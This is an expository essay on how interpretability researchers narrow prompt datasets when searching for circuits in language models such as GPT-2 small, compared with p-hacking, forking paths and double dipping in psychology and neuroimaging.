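# Researcher degrees of freedom in narrowing tasks until a clean circuit appears

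## What a circuit is and how one is found

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by working out the computation inside it. In language models, they often look for circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour, such as picking the right name to end a sentence. Researchers usually find a circuit on a narrow set of prompts that they wrote themselves, and if the result is untidy, they can narrow the prompts further and look again. Each of these choices may be defensible. Methodologists call such choices in collecting, analysing and reporting data *researcher degrees of freedom*, and every circuit study has to choose its prompts.

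### The model as a graph

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next. Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these components as passing information through a residual stream. At each position, the stream is a running sum of the original token vector and the outputs of earlier layers. Heads and MLP blocks read from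 this sum and add their results to it.

Because everything goes into one sum, the output of any component can reach every later component directly. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and an edge wherever one node's output feeds another. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, the model that circuit researchers have studied most. OpenAI released it in 2019, and it has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, which is tiny by present standards. Circuit research rests on the hope that a small fraction of a model's edges accounts for nearly all of any one behaviour.

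### The IOI circuit

One of the most studied cases comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study led from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. GPT-2 small is given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". John is the subject of the sentence and Mary the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. The team chose it partly because a simple algorithm solves it: find all the names so far, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

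Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. The heads fall into seven classes, most of which correspond to parts of that algorithm. *Duplicate Token Heads* act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before. *Induction Heads* produce a similar signal less directly. *Previous Token Heads* copy information about the first "John" one position to the right, and the Induction Heads, acting at the second "John", read it from there. Four *S-Inhibition Heads* (S for subject) carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it causes the three *Name Mover Heads* to attend to "Mary" instead of "John". The Name Mover Heads then copy "Mary" to the output.

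The remaining two classes fit the algorithm less well. Two *Negative Name Mover Heads* lower the logit of whatever name they attend to, which makes the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging spares the model large losses when it is wrong. The other class, eight *Backup Name Mover Heads*, makes up nearly a third of the circuit. The team discovered their role only after removing all three regular Name Mover Heads. Performance dropped by just 5% because the backup heads had taken over.

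### From a behaviour to a subgraph

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the workflow that the IOI study and several others had followed. The workflow starts with a behaviour that the model reliably shows and a dataset of prompts that elicit it. Researchers use these prompts only to observe the model, not to train it.

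Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, which are sentence frames with slots for names, places and objects. They filled the slots from a list of 100 English first names and a hand-made list of 20 common words. They kept only single-token words so that prompts from the same template line up position by position. The task distribution is the resulting set of prompts and the probability of drawing each one.

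Most methods also need a counterfactual prompt for every original, similar to it but without the feature of interest. For IOI, Wang and colleagues used the same templates with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but leaves no right answer because no name repeats. The choice of counterfactual affects which components the experiment finds. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that swapping in new names while keeping the pattern of repetition locates the components that represent the names, but not those that detect the repetition. Writing good pairs is laborious for anything less regular than a template. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), who describe their circuit analysis library in *CircuitKIT*, see this as the practical bottleneck that has largely limited circuit discovery to a handful of standard tasks.

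The next step is to choose a metric, usually the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", averaged over the task distribution. Heimersheim and Nanda favour it because anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, leaving only what affects the choice between the names. Over 100,000 IOI prompts, GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56 and ranks the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 would make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

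Researchers also have to decide how finely to divide the model. The nodes can be whole layers, heads or single neurons, and the same head at different token positions can count as different nodes. Wang and colleagues treated heads this way and left all MLP blocks intact. Removing every MLP block after the first layer leaves the model completely unable to do the task, so the 26 heads cannot do it on their own.

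The search itself relies on activation patching. An activation is the value that a component outputs on a given prompt, and patching means overwriting it with a value from elsewhere. For one attention head and one pair of IOI prompts, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt, with its three unrelated names, and save the head's activation.
2. Run the model on the original prompt, but when the computation reaches that head, replace its activation with the saved one.
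3. Let all later layers compute as usual, and read off the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
4. Compare this with the logit difference from an untouched run. A large fall means that the head was carrying information the behaviour needs.
5. Repeat for the other heads, and average over many pairs of prompts.

One can also patch in the opposite direction, from the original prompt into the counterfactual one. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that this tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, whereas the procedure above tests whether it is necessary. Wang and colleagues used a refinement called path patching, in which the replaced activation affects only one chosen route through the graph. They used it to work backwards from the output, looking first for heads that write directly to the logits, then for heads that influence those, and so on until they reached the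 duplicated name.

Researchers remove a component by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with zero, with a mean over many prompts, or with its value on another prompt. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they used means over the three-name prompts, taken separately for each template. A head ablated this way still passes on the grammar of the sentence, but no information about which name repeats.

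Tens of thousands of edges are too many to test by hand, so researchers now automate much of the work. ACDC, an algorithm from Conmy and colleagues, works from the output back to the input, patching one edge at a time and deleting the edge if the patch shifts the model's predictions by less than a threshold that the researcher sets. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), from Hanna and colleagues, estimates the effect of patching each edge by multiplying the change in activation by an averaged gradient. The gradient is how steeply the metric responds to that edge, and it is averaged over several blends of the two prompts. Either method can discard almost the entire graph. On a task in which GPT-2 small completes a span of years, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that EAP-IG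 did best on average at locating circuits.

The components that remain after pruning still need to be interpreted. Researchers look at where each head attends, guess its function, and test the guess with small experiments. For instance, to check that Name Mover Heads copy names, Wang and colleagues simulated each head attending to a name and examined its output. For all three heads, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

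### Scoring the result

The standard test of a finished circuit is its faithfulness: how closely the circuit alone, with the rest of the model ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour. Definitions vary, but a common one, which Mueller and colleagues adopt, is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the mean logit difference, G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component ablated. The formula measures how much of the difference in m between ∅ and G the circuit recovers.

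Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the empty circuit 0.5, and the circuit 3.3. Then f = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the behaviour.

The score can fall below 0, when the circuit does worse than the empty one, or rise above 1. If a different circuit reached a logit difference of 4.7 on the same prompts, its score would be 4.2 / 3.5 = 1.2. A score above 1 occurs when the pruning removes components that lowered the logit difference. In the IOI case, a circuit that keeps the Name Mover Heads and drops the Negative ones can produce a larger logit difference in favor of "Mary" than GPT-2 small does. It would then outperform the model on the task but describe the model less accurately. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) scored several IOI circuits by this formula with mean ablation. The 26-head circuit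 scored 0.956, while circuits from two automated methods scored 1.167 and 1.486. All such scores also depend on the kind of ablation and the metric.

A circuit can score close to 1 and still fail to match the model on some prompts, because m is an average. Zhang and colleagues separated the prompts that GPT-2 small gets right from the fewer than 1% that it gets wrong. The 26-head circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the correct answers but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. Errors are so rare on these prompts that they barely affect the average.

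Wang and colleagues were wary of relying on faithfulness. Their circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance on their measure, which directly compares the circuit's logit difference with the model's, but a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did comparably well. They therefore also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still behaved alike. The two did behave alike for randomly chosen sets of heads, but a deliberate search for sets that would make them differ found some for which the logit differences diverged by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original 3.56. The circuit, which is the best known in the field, is therefore a good approximation on average but not for every set of heads removed.

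### Who builds the dataset

Every quantity in the faithfulness formula is an average over prompts, so a circuit's score is always relative to a particular task distribution. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, observe that tasks in circuit research are human concepts that "are not formally specified but are operationalized through a dataset". In the original study of "indirect object identification", the task consists of prompts built from 15 templates, 100 first names and a short list of places and objects, although its name suggests a general skill of English grammar.

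The counterfactual prompts also help define the task. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, an IOI counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, so the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name rather than simply producing the indirect object. More generally, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching results don't show how the model behaves outside the prompts in the experiment. They recommend narrow variations for exploring and a wide distribution of prompts for confirming a circuit.

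It is less clear how often researchers change the dataset along the way. *MechRL* (2026), a paper on automating the search, presents the behaviour, dataset, metric and graph as choices researchers make once per behaviour, before any pruning starts. Conmy and colleagues instead describe a loop in which researchers repeat the steps with a slightly different dataset or level of detail "until they are satisfied with the explanation of the circuit components". If that is how the work goes, automating the search, as ACDC and EAP-IG do, does not remove the loop, because a person still writes the prompts and decides when the explanation is satisfactory.

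Each round of such a loop may have an innocent reason. The first batch of prompts can contain mistakes or mix two distinct behaviours. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found that different prompt formats go with different circuits even within IOI. But the researcher looking for the circuit also builds the dataset that defines the task, and may rebuild it after seeing the results. When a clean circuit finally appears, it is unclear how much of its cleanness comes from the model and how much from the selection of prompts.

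## How researchers choose and narrow a task

Researchers narrow a task distribution by choosing which behaviour to study, writing the templates for it, limiting the words that can fill the slots, and sometimes dropping the prompts the model gets wrong. The best-known circuit studies describe these choices and give sensible reasons for many of them, but they rarely report when each choice was made. The timing matters because a researcher who has already seen an untidy circuit can pick the restriction that tidies it.

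### Choosing the behaviour

In October 2022, Redwood Research asked the public to suggest behaviours of GPT-2 small that its interpretability team could explain. The request, *Help out Redwood Research's interpretability team by finding heuristics implemented by GPT-2*, describes an ideal task that occurs in GPT-2's training text, preferably in a form that a regular expression (a search pattern for text) can pick out. A simple heuristic solves the task, ideally one that a programmer could write as a Python function. GPT-2 small also already follows that heuristic, which rules out many tasks because Redwood considered the model "frankly not that good at most things". The model only had to give the heuristic's answer a high enough probability, and the heuristic could fail on some instances.

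Redwood already had a list of candidate tasks. In one, the model continues "In a statement released by the Big Government Agency (" with "BGA". In others, it can produce a plausible email address from a name and an employer, or follow "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", despite the singular noun just before. Redwood thought that acronyms and induction (continuing a sequence the way it continued earlier in the text) met the criteria best. Indirect object identification (IOI) met them less well because its instances are harder to search for. The team was less interested in closing brackets, docstrings and close variants of known tasks.

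Readers could try out prompts in a web app and post what they found. One reported that GPT-2 small continues "from 1874 to" with another year, usually a later one. The next year, Hanna, Liu and Variengien published a circuit for much the same behaviour in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023). They had studied it in a Redwood research programme, and they don't mention where the idea came from. Another suggestion was unit conversion. When asked to turn miles into kilometres, the model mostly gets the format right and the number wrong. A reply suggested that the model might use rough heuristics, since it seems to get the number of digits (three) right. Unit conversion in this form is a real behaviour of GPT-2 small, but it fits the criteria poorly because no simple rule produces the model's numbers.

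Redwood was therefore looking for behaviours that someone can describe briefly before examining the model's internals. Such a behaviour may still lack a clean circuit, because a model can give the same answers as a simple rule by messier means. The IOI circuit, for example, includes backup and negative heads, which make it messier than the three-step algorithm that solves the task. But if most behaviours chosen this way do have fairly clean circuits, we can infer little about how common such circuits are across all of a model's behaviours.

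The team that studied indirect object identification (IOI) called their kind of work "streetlight interpretability", because researchers study the behaviours they can already see clearly and remain unaware of the rest. They said that they try to pick tasks they expect to succeed at, and that this selects for behaviours that are easy to interpret. They thought IOI was probably unrepresentative, both of how hard interpretability is in general and of the behaviours people might most want to understand.

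They also wanted a crisp, algorithmic task because an algorithm has discrete steps, which seem more likely to leave discrete components in the model. A single circuit is also more likely to produce most of the behaviour in such a task, whereas a vaguer behaviour may come from many circuits. Conmy and colleagues say the field prefers clearly defined behaviours for a similar reason, and add that explaining a language model on its entire training distribution is currently intractable. In an appendix of advice for other researchers, Hanna and colleagues write that smaller, simpler tasks will probably give results that are easier to interpret. They warn that a complex task such as natural language inference, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, could need different circuits for different questions.

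Wang and colleagues defend narrow examples by comparing them to model organisms in biology. Biologists study fruit flies and learn things that hold for other species. This seems a good argument for using IOI as a source of ideas about what to look for elsewhere. Nobody would have predicted the backup heads, for instance, from the task alone. It is a weaker argument for general claims about how interpretable language models are, because an organism chosen for being easy to study does not show how easy others will be to study. Sharkey and colleagues, in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), use the streetlight phrase to warn that methods and insights from such tasks may not transfer to more complex settings that matter for safety.

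Newer studies still choose simple behaviours, and some also choose which results to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code with most of the weights set to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then wrote 20 simple tasks by hand that each require the model to choose between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. They pruned the models to a small circuit for every task and reported the average circuit size over all 20, but they explained in detail only three tasks, "chosen for their apparent simplicity", and spent about a day of work on each circuit. Two of the three involve closing strings and brackets, which is close to what Redwood was less excited about in 2022.

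It is unclear whether "simplicity" refers to the tasks or to the pruned circuits. If it refers to the circuits, the three tasks were chosen after the first results. Either way, the choice cannot have affected the average over all 20 tasks, but it does affect how far one can generalise from the detailed explanations, since the other 17 circuits may be harder to understand.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that they selected cases after seeing results. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which use a more interpretable substitute for the model to trace the steps from a single prompt to the model's output. They got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they present are successes and, in their words, "undoubtedly a biased sample". As far as they could,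 they ran their validation experiments only after picking the cases, which makes it less likely that they kept a case because its validation had gone well. The one-quarter figure is rough and depends on what they found satisfying, but it gives readers an idea of how many attempts the successes were drawn from. In explaining how they chose their tasks, neither Wang and colleagues nor Hanna and colleagues give a comparable count of the behaviours they looked at and dropped.

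### Writing the templates

After choosing a behaviour, researchers usually use templates to generate prompts that show it, partly for two technical reasons. First, templates make it easy to ensure that original and counterfactual prompts "differ in a controlled way", which is why *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses them. Second, templates make it easy to keep both prompts in a pair the same length in tokens. Rai and colleagues do this because their method patches activations position by position, and if the lengths differed, it would be unclear which positions correspond.

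These general reasons for using templates don't settle which templates to use, or how many. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 for IOI, each with the two names in either order, and most are about two people who go somewhere together before one gives the other an object. They don't explain why they picked those 15. Hanna and colleagues used a single template for their main experiments, "The <noun> lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", where the model should complete the second year with two digits greater than YY. They warn in an appendix that the choice of dataset effectively defines the scope of the phenomenon, so the dataset should match the task researchers intend to study. One sentence about the duration of events is a narrow basis for a general "greater-than" operation, and they later tried the circuit on other sentences.

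The IOI team thought that GPT-2 small probably uses subtly different circuits for different templates, even among their 15, and that they had found the one most active across the whole set. As evidence, they reported that the logit difference has a standard deviation of about 40%, which they could not explain well. If that means 40% of the mean of 3.56, one standard deviation is about 1.4. "Mary" would then be about 8 times as probable as "John" on a prompt one standard deviation below the mean, and about 145 times as probable on a prompt one above it.

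A spread of this size does not prove that there are several circuits, because the same heads could respond more strongly to some sentences than to others. The meaning of the words may also interfere. The team pointed out that someone who gives a bone may be giving it to a dog, while someone who gives a kiss is probably giving it to a person. They could not tell these possibilities apart because they had always averaged their results over the full set of prompts, but they expected any other circuits to be variations on the one they found. If such variations exist, the mix of templates partly determines which circuit appears in the average. Franco and colleagues later found that different IOI prompt formats go with different circuits, which makes this more plausible.

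*A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023) gives the clearest account of a template changing partway through a study. A docstring is a description inside a Python function and often lists the function's arguments by name, one per line. Heimersheim and Janiak scanned a dataset of code for examples where a four-layer model did much better than a similar three-layer one, and docstrings were the clearest case they found. The four-layer model predicted the next argument name correctly about 75% of the time.

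They then considered three ways the model might be doing this. It could look in the function's definition for the last argument named in the docstring and copy the one that follows. It could also count lines, so that the third line gets the third argument. Or it could rule out arguments that had already appeared twice. They were fairly certain that the model used at least the first two methods to some degree. To isolate the lookup method, they added extra argument names to the definition, so that counting lines or ruling out repeated names would no longer give the right answer. On the new prompts, the model's success rate fell to 56%.

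Heimersheim and Janiak narrowed the task after a first look at the results, to get a cleaner object of study. This seems entirely defensible, since they explained the change and reported both success rates, and the new prompts made the model look worse. But narrowing the task also changed which behavior the circuit explains. The eight heads they found, which get 42% of the new prompts right on their own, carry out one method on prompts where the other methods fail. On ordinary docstrings, the model probably combines at least two methods, which a reader who remembers only that there is a "docstring circuit" will miss.

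### Limiting the vocabulary

Most restrictions on words come from how models split text into tokens. GPT-2 stores frequent strings as single tokens and breaks rarer ones into pieces. Researchers want single-token answers so that they can read the model's preference from one set of logits. They also want the other words in the slots to have a fixed length, which is why the IOI names, places and objects are all single tokens.

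The greater-than task shows how narrowing a task can remove a recognisable part of a behaviour. GPT-2 splits "1732" into "17" and "32", but it stores "1700" and the years of the twentieth century as single tokens. In normal text, "00" would therefore never follow "17" as a separate token, so Hanna and colleagues excluded all single-token years. They also dropped the highest and lowest remaining year of each century as start years, so that every prompt would have at least one right and one wrong answer. These careful choices make the measurements meaningful, but they also mean that the circuit study does not cover the years that appear most often in GPT-2's training text, where the model might have memorised more.

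In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) chose three-letter acronyms mainly because earlier circuit studies had only looked at predictions of a single token, and here the model has to predict three in a row. They required each noun to consist of exactly two tokens, the first being just the capital letter, and each acronym to split into three one-letter tokens, with the stated aim of isolating the behaviour and reducing noise. This left 381 of 6,775 common English nouns (about 6%) and 2,740 of the 17,576 possible three-letter combinations. They then excluded acronyms containing X, Q or U, since few common nouns begin with those letters, which left 1,154. From these lists they built 800 prompts.

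García-Carrasco and colleagues introduce the task with "The Chief Executive Officer" and "CEO", but that phrase would almost certainly fail their filters, because GPT-2 stores a common word like "Chief" as a single token. The prompts that pass look like "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (WVZ)". The researchers regard the rarity of such acronyms as an advantage, since the model cannot have memorised them. This is good support for the conclusion that GPT-2 small can build an acronym from initial letters, but it doesn't show whether the same heads produce "CEO", where the model could rely on memory instead.

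They also tested whether the choice of nouns mattered by replacing them with made-up words, each a capital letter followed by one to three random lower-case tokens. The results were the same, which is useful evidence that the circuit doesn't depend on those 381 nouns. However, the first letter of each made-up word is still a separate token, so the test relaxes the noun list and the length limit but keeps the restriction that excludes most everyday words.

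### Requiring the model to succeed

Researchers generally want a model that can already do the task. Hanna and colleagues write that if the model cannot solve the task, there may be no circuit to find, so it should at least behave consistently, even if it isn't exactly right. Before looking for a circuit, they tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts and found that it put far more probability on valid years than on invalid ones. García-Carrasco and colleagues made a similar check first.

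Checking a model's average performance on a task leaves in the prompts that the model gets wrong. Some researchers remove those prompts. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), for example, filters the IOI dataset so that GPT-2 small performs the task perfectly, whereas Wang and colleagues had kept the prompts it got wrong.

Removing the prompts a model gets wrong matters more when the model fails often. It makes little difference on the original IOI prompts, where GPT-2 small almost never prefers the wrong name. On Heimersheim and Janiak's revised docstrings, the same filter would remove 44% of the prompts, and the circuit would then describe only the model's successes. But even the few errors on IOI are informative. Zhang and colleagues needed them to show that the 26-head circuit misses most of the model's mistakes. Researchers may reasonably ignore the failures if they want to know how a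 model can identify an indirect object, but not if they want to predict when it will go wrong.

By 2026, software was checking for several of these restrictions automatically. The CircuitKIT library from Seth and colleagues grades a new task on eight core points, including whether the paired prompts have the same number of tokens, whether the answer is a single token, and whether the model already answers correctly often enough. Explicit, shared criteria are an improvement on each team setting its own, but they may also steer people away from behaviours that score badly, such as answers several words long or tasks the model only partly manages.

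### The order of events

The table below lists the restrictions in five of these studies, the reasons the researchers gave, and what they reported about timing.

| Study | Templates | Vocabulary | Model success | Reasons | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Wang and colleagues | 15, with names in either order | 100 names and 20 places and objects, all single tokens | 99.3% on the prompts, with errors left in | For the behaviour and the single tokens, but not for the 15 templates | No order given |
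| Greater-than, Hanna and colleagues | One | 120 nouns; no single-token years | Checked before the circuit search | For the simple task and the excluded years | No order given for the template or exclusions |
| Acronyms, García-Carrasco and colleagues | One | 381 of 6,775 nouns; 1,154 of 17,576 acronyms | Checked before the circuit search | For each filter | Presented as before the search; no mention of earlier versions |
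| Docstrings, Heimersheim and Janiak | One, with extra arguments added later | Random argument names | About 75% at first, 56% after the change | To isolate one of several methods | After the first results |
| Sparse models, Gao and colleagues | 20 hand-made tasks, three explained in detail | Two possible answers per task | Circuits pruned to a fixed target loss | Simple, unambiguous tasks; "apparent simplicity" for the three | Unclear for the choice of three |

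Only the docstring study clearly records a restriction that followed a result. The other studies may also have had such restrictions, since papers normally describe the final dataset and then the experiments on it, whatever order the work was done in. Hanna and colleagues distinguish "initial experiments" from a final set that Hanna developed and ran in their note on contributions, but they don't say whether the template or the excluded years changed in between.

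In the IOI paper, Wang and colleagues explain that they took their ablation means over the three-name prompts because a mean over ordinary IOI prompts would not remove enough information. They don't mention there that they had first used ordinary IOI prompts. With those prompts, removing the heads that detect the repeated name had surprisingly little effect, because the mean still contained the information that some name repeats. After working out the problem, they changed the prompts. This correction makes the circuit more credible, but we know about it only because the team described it separately. From the paper alone, a reader would probably assume that the team had planned the three-name prompts from the start.

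Some descriptions are also too imprecise to reconstruct the final dataset, let alone earlier versions. Hanna and colleagues write in one place that they drew start years from the centuries beginning with 11 to 17, which would allow at most 679 years (97 per century), and in another that they drew from 768 valid years between 1000 and 1899. García-Carrasco and colleagues arrive at 1,154 possible acronyms but then describe sampling from 152. These discrepancies are probably slips or leftovers from an earlier draft, and they may not affect the results, but they suggest that the exact task distribution got less attention than the circuit.

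Timing is less of a worry when researchers reuse a dataset. Besides IOI, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* includes the quotation-mark task from Gao and colleagues' sparse models. Researchers who reuse such a task unchanged cannot have adapted its templates to their own results. But they inherit the original choice of an easy behaviour, and they still decide which standard tasks to include and whether to filter them. Reuse also doesn't remove the worry about timing in the original studies. If a team went through several datasets in the loop that Conmy and colleagues describe and presented only the last one, its paper would look the same as if the first dataset had worked.

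## How flexible analysis produces false findings in other sciences

Psychologists and neuroscientists have been working on a similar problem since about 2010. A paper in these fields normally presents one analysis, and readers cannot see which others the researchers tried or would have tried. Researchers can get false findings by running many tests and reporting the best one, choosing a single test after looking at the data, or measuring an effect on the same data they used to decide where to look. These errors are different and need different remedies, though people often call them all p-hacking.

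Most of the debate concerns significance tests. A researcher calculates a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect (the null hypothesis). By convention, a result with p below 0.05 is statistically significant. If there is no effect, a single test planned in advance will give a false positive 5% of the time.

### Running many tests

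Suppose a researcher runs k independent tests, each with a false-positive rate of a, and there is no real effect in any of them. Each test correctly finds nothing with probability 1 − a, and all of them do so with probability (1 − a)^k. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − (1 − a)^k

When no real effect exists and the significance threshold is 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% for 5 independent tests and 64% for 20. A researcher who runs 20 such tests and reports only the significant results will therefore have a false finding to publish about two times in three.

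Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, a sign of brain activity, in small cubes called voxels. A scan can contain over 100,000 voxels, and researchers often test each one separately. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 of the 8,064 voxels they tested were significantly more active during the photographs than during rest, and several of these formed a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

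Chance alone would produce about eight such voxels on average. Finding sixteen is not very surprising, because the team smoothed the images, as is usual. Smoothing makes neighbouring voxels share noise, so false positives tend to clump. When the team applied standard corrections for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at a much looser threshold of 0.25.

The simplest such correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests, 0.05 becomes 0.0025, and the chance of any false positive falls to just under 5%. This requires knowing how many tests were run. The software counted them in the salmon study, but in most research nobody keeps count.

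Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for these uncounted choices and simulated four common ones. For each scenario, they drew 15,000 random samples with no real effect, starting from two conditions with 20 observations each, and counted how often at least one of the analyses those choices allowed was significant.

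| What the simulated researcher could do | False-positive rate at p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Test two correlated outcome measures and their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per condition if the result is not yet significant | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any pair or the overall trend | 12.6% |
| Choose the measure and add observations | 14.4% |
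| Choose the measure, add observations and control for gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Each freedom alone roughly doubles the error rate, and all four together raise it to 60.7% because the options multiply. Three ways to measure the outcome, two sample sizes, three ways to handle gender and four ways to compare conditions allow up to 72 different analyses. These overlap heavily, so they produce a false positive only about as often as 18 independent tests would by the formula above. Even at a stricter threshold of p < 0.01, 21.5% of the samples gave a significant result when all four freedoms were used.

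Simmons and colleagues also ran an experiment that reached an impossible conclusion. They randomly assigned 20 students to hear either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track. The students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger by birth date than the others, after controlling for their fathers' ages (p = 0.040). Every number in the report was accurate, but it left out that the team had tested 34 students, some of whom heard a third song, and had collected about a dozen other measures. The team had also checked the results after roughly every ten students to decide whether to stop. Without the control for father's age, the difference was smaller and far from significant (p = 0.33).

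About 70% of behavioural scientists in a survey the paper cites admitted to checking their results during data collection, which may seem the most innocent of these choices. In the simulations, a researcher who started with 10 observations per condition and tested again after each additional observation per condition, up to 50, got a false positive 22% of the time.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recall that they and many colleagues had readily admitted to dropping measures, conditions or participants to reach significance. They had considered this about as bad as jaywalking until they ran the simulations. They later named the practice "p-hacking". They had also considered correcting the significance threshold, as in brain imaging, but rejected the idea because nobody can say which or how many freedoms contributed to a given finding, and any rule for counting them could itself be applied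 flexibly.

### Choosing one test after seeing the data

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that even when a researcher runs only one analysis, the p-value is wrong if different data would have led them to run a different one.

Gelman and Loken use notation to distinguish forking paths from p-hacking. Let y be the data, φ the analysis choices and T the resulting test. A researcher who fixed φ in advance, for instance by preregistration, computes T(y; φ). A researcher who p-hacks computes T for many values of φ and reports the best result. On a forking path, the researcher computes a single test, T(y; φ(y)), in which the analysis choices depend on the data. Gelman and Loken think this last case is the common one, and they regret that words like "fishing" and "p-hacking" make honest researchers think the criticism doesn't apply to them.

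Gelman and Loken discuss a 2013 study by Beall and Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink than other women. Beall and Tracy said they had tested one specific hypothesis taken from earlier work. Gelman and Loken accept this but point out that many different results would have confirmed the hypothesis. An effect for red alone or pink alone would have fitted it, as would an effect only among the college students or only among the older women recruited online. Beall and Tracy could also have chosen the days differently. They counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as peak fertility and compared them with all other days. One health website gives days 10 to 17, and a similar study in the same journal that year left several parts of the cycle out of its comparison.

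Choosing what to test after seeing the data raises the false-positive rate even when the researcher runs only one test and reports it honestly. Suppose that fertility has no effect on clothing, and a researcher looks at a chart of the red and pink shirts and tests only the colour with the bigger difference. If the two comparisons are independent and equally precise, this test will be significant whenever either of them would have been, which is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time, nearly twice the intended 5%.

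One objection is that this criticises people for things they did not do, and nobody can observe which test Beall and Tracy would have run on other data. Gelman and Loken reply that a p-value is already a statement about data that did not occur, so anyone who reports one has to say what they would have done with such data. This seems right, but it also makes the size of the problem in any particular study a matter of judgement. Beall and Tracy answered with details of their statistical analysis, which Gelman (2014) linked to and discussed in a blog post without changing his position.

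Researchers can also answer that their paper would have been different with different data, because a paper should report what its authors found. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this, but they reply that such a paper is exploratory, and that its p-value no longer means that chance would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. They add that forking paths would matter much less with large effects, large samples and precise measurements. They worry about small, noisy studies, where chance patterns are big enough to look like findings.

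Researchers can also change the hypothesis to fit the data. The psychologist Norbert Kerr named this practice in *HARKing* (1998), short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". It means presenting a hypothesis based on the results as if it had come before them. In the clothing example, a researcher who found an effect only for pink could write an introduction about why pink signals fertility, and readers would take the result as a successful prediction. Kerr reported survey data suggesting that at least some forms of HARKing were common and that researchers widely saw them as inappropriate.

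Kerr suspected that HARKing's harms outweighed its benefits but called this a complex question that needed research. In *The Costs of HARKing*, Rubin (2019) rejected twelve harms that Kerr had proposed as misconceived, wrongly blamed on HARKing, or lacking evidence. Part of the disagreement is about what makes evidence good. Whether the hypothesis or the data came first seems irrelevant if they fit equally well either way, but it matters if it indicates how many other hypotheses the researcher would have been happy to write up.

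### Selecting and measuring on the same data

Circular analysis, or "double dipping", can exaggerate an effect even when the effect is real. If a researcher picks the voxels that respond most strongly in a brain scan, some will be included because noise happened to raise their measured response. Measuring those voxels on the same data counts that noise again, whereas the noise in new data would average out to zero.

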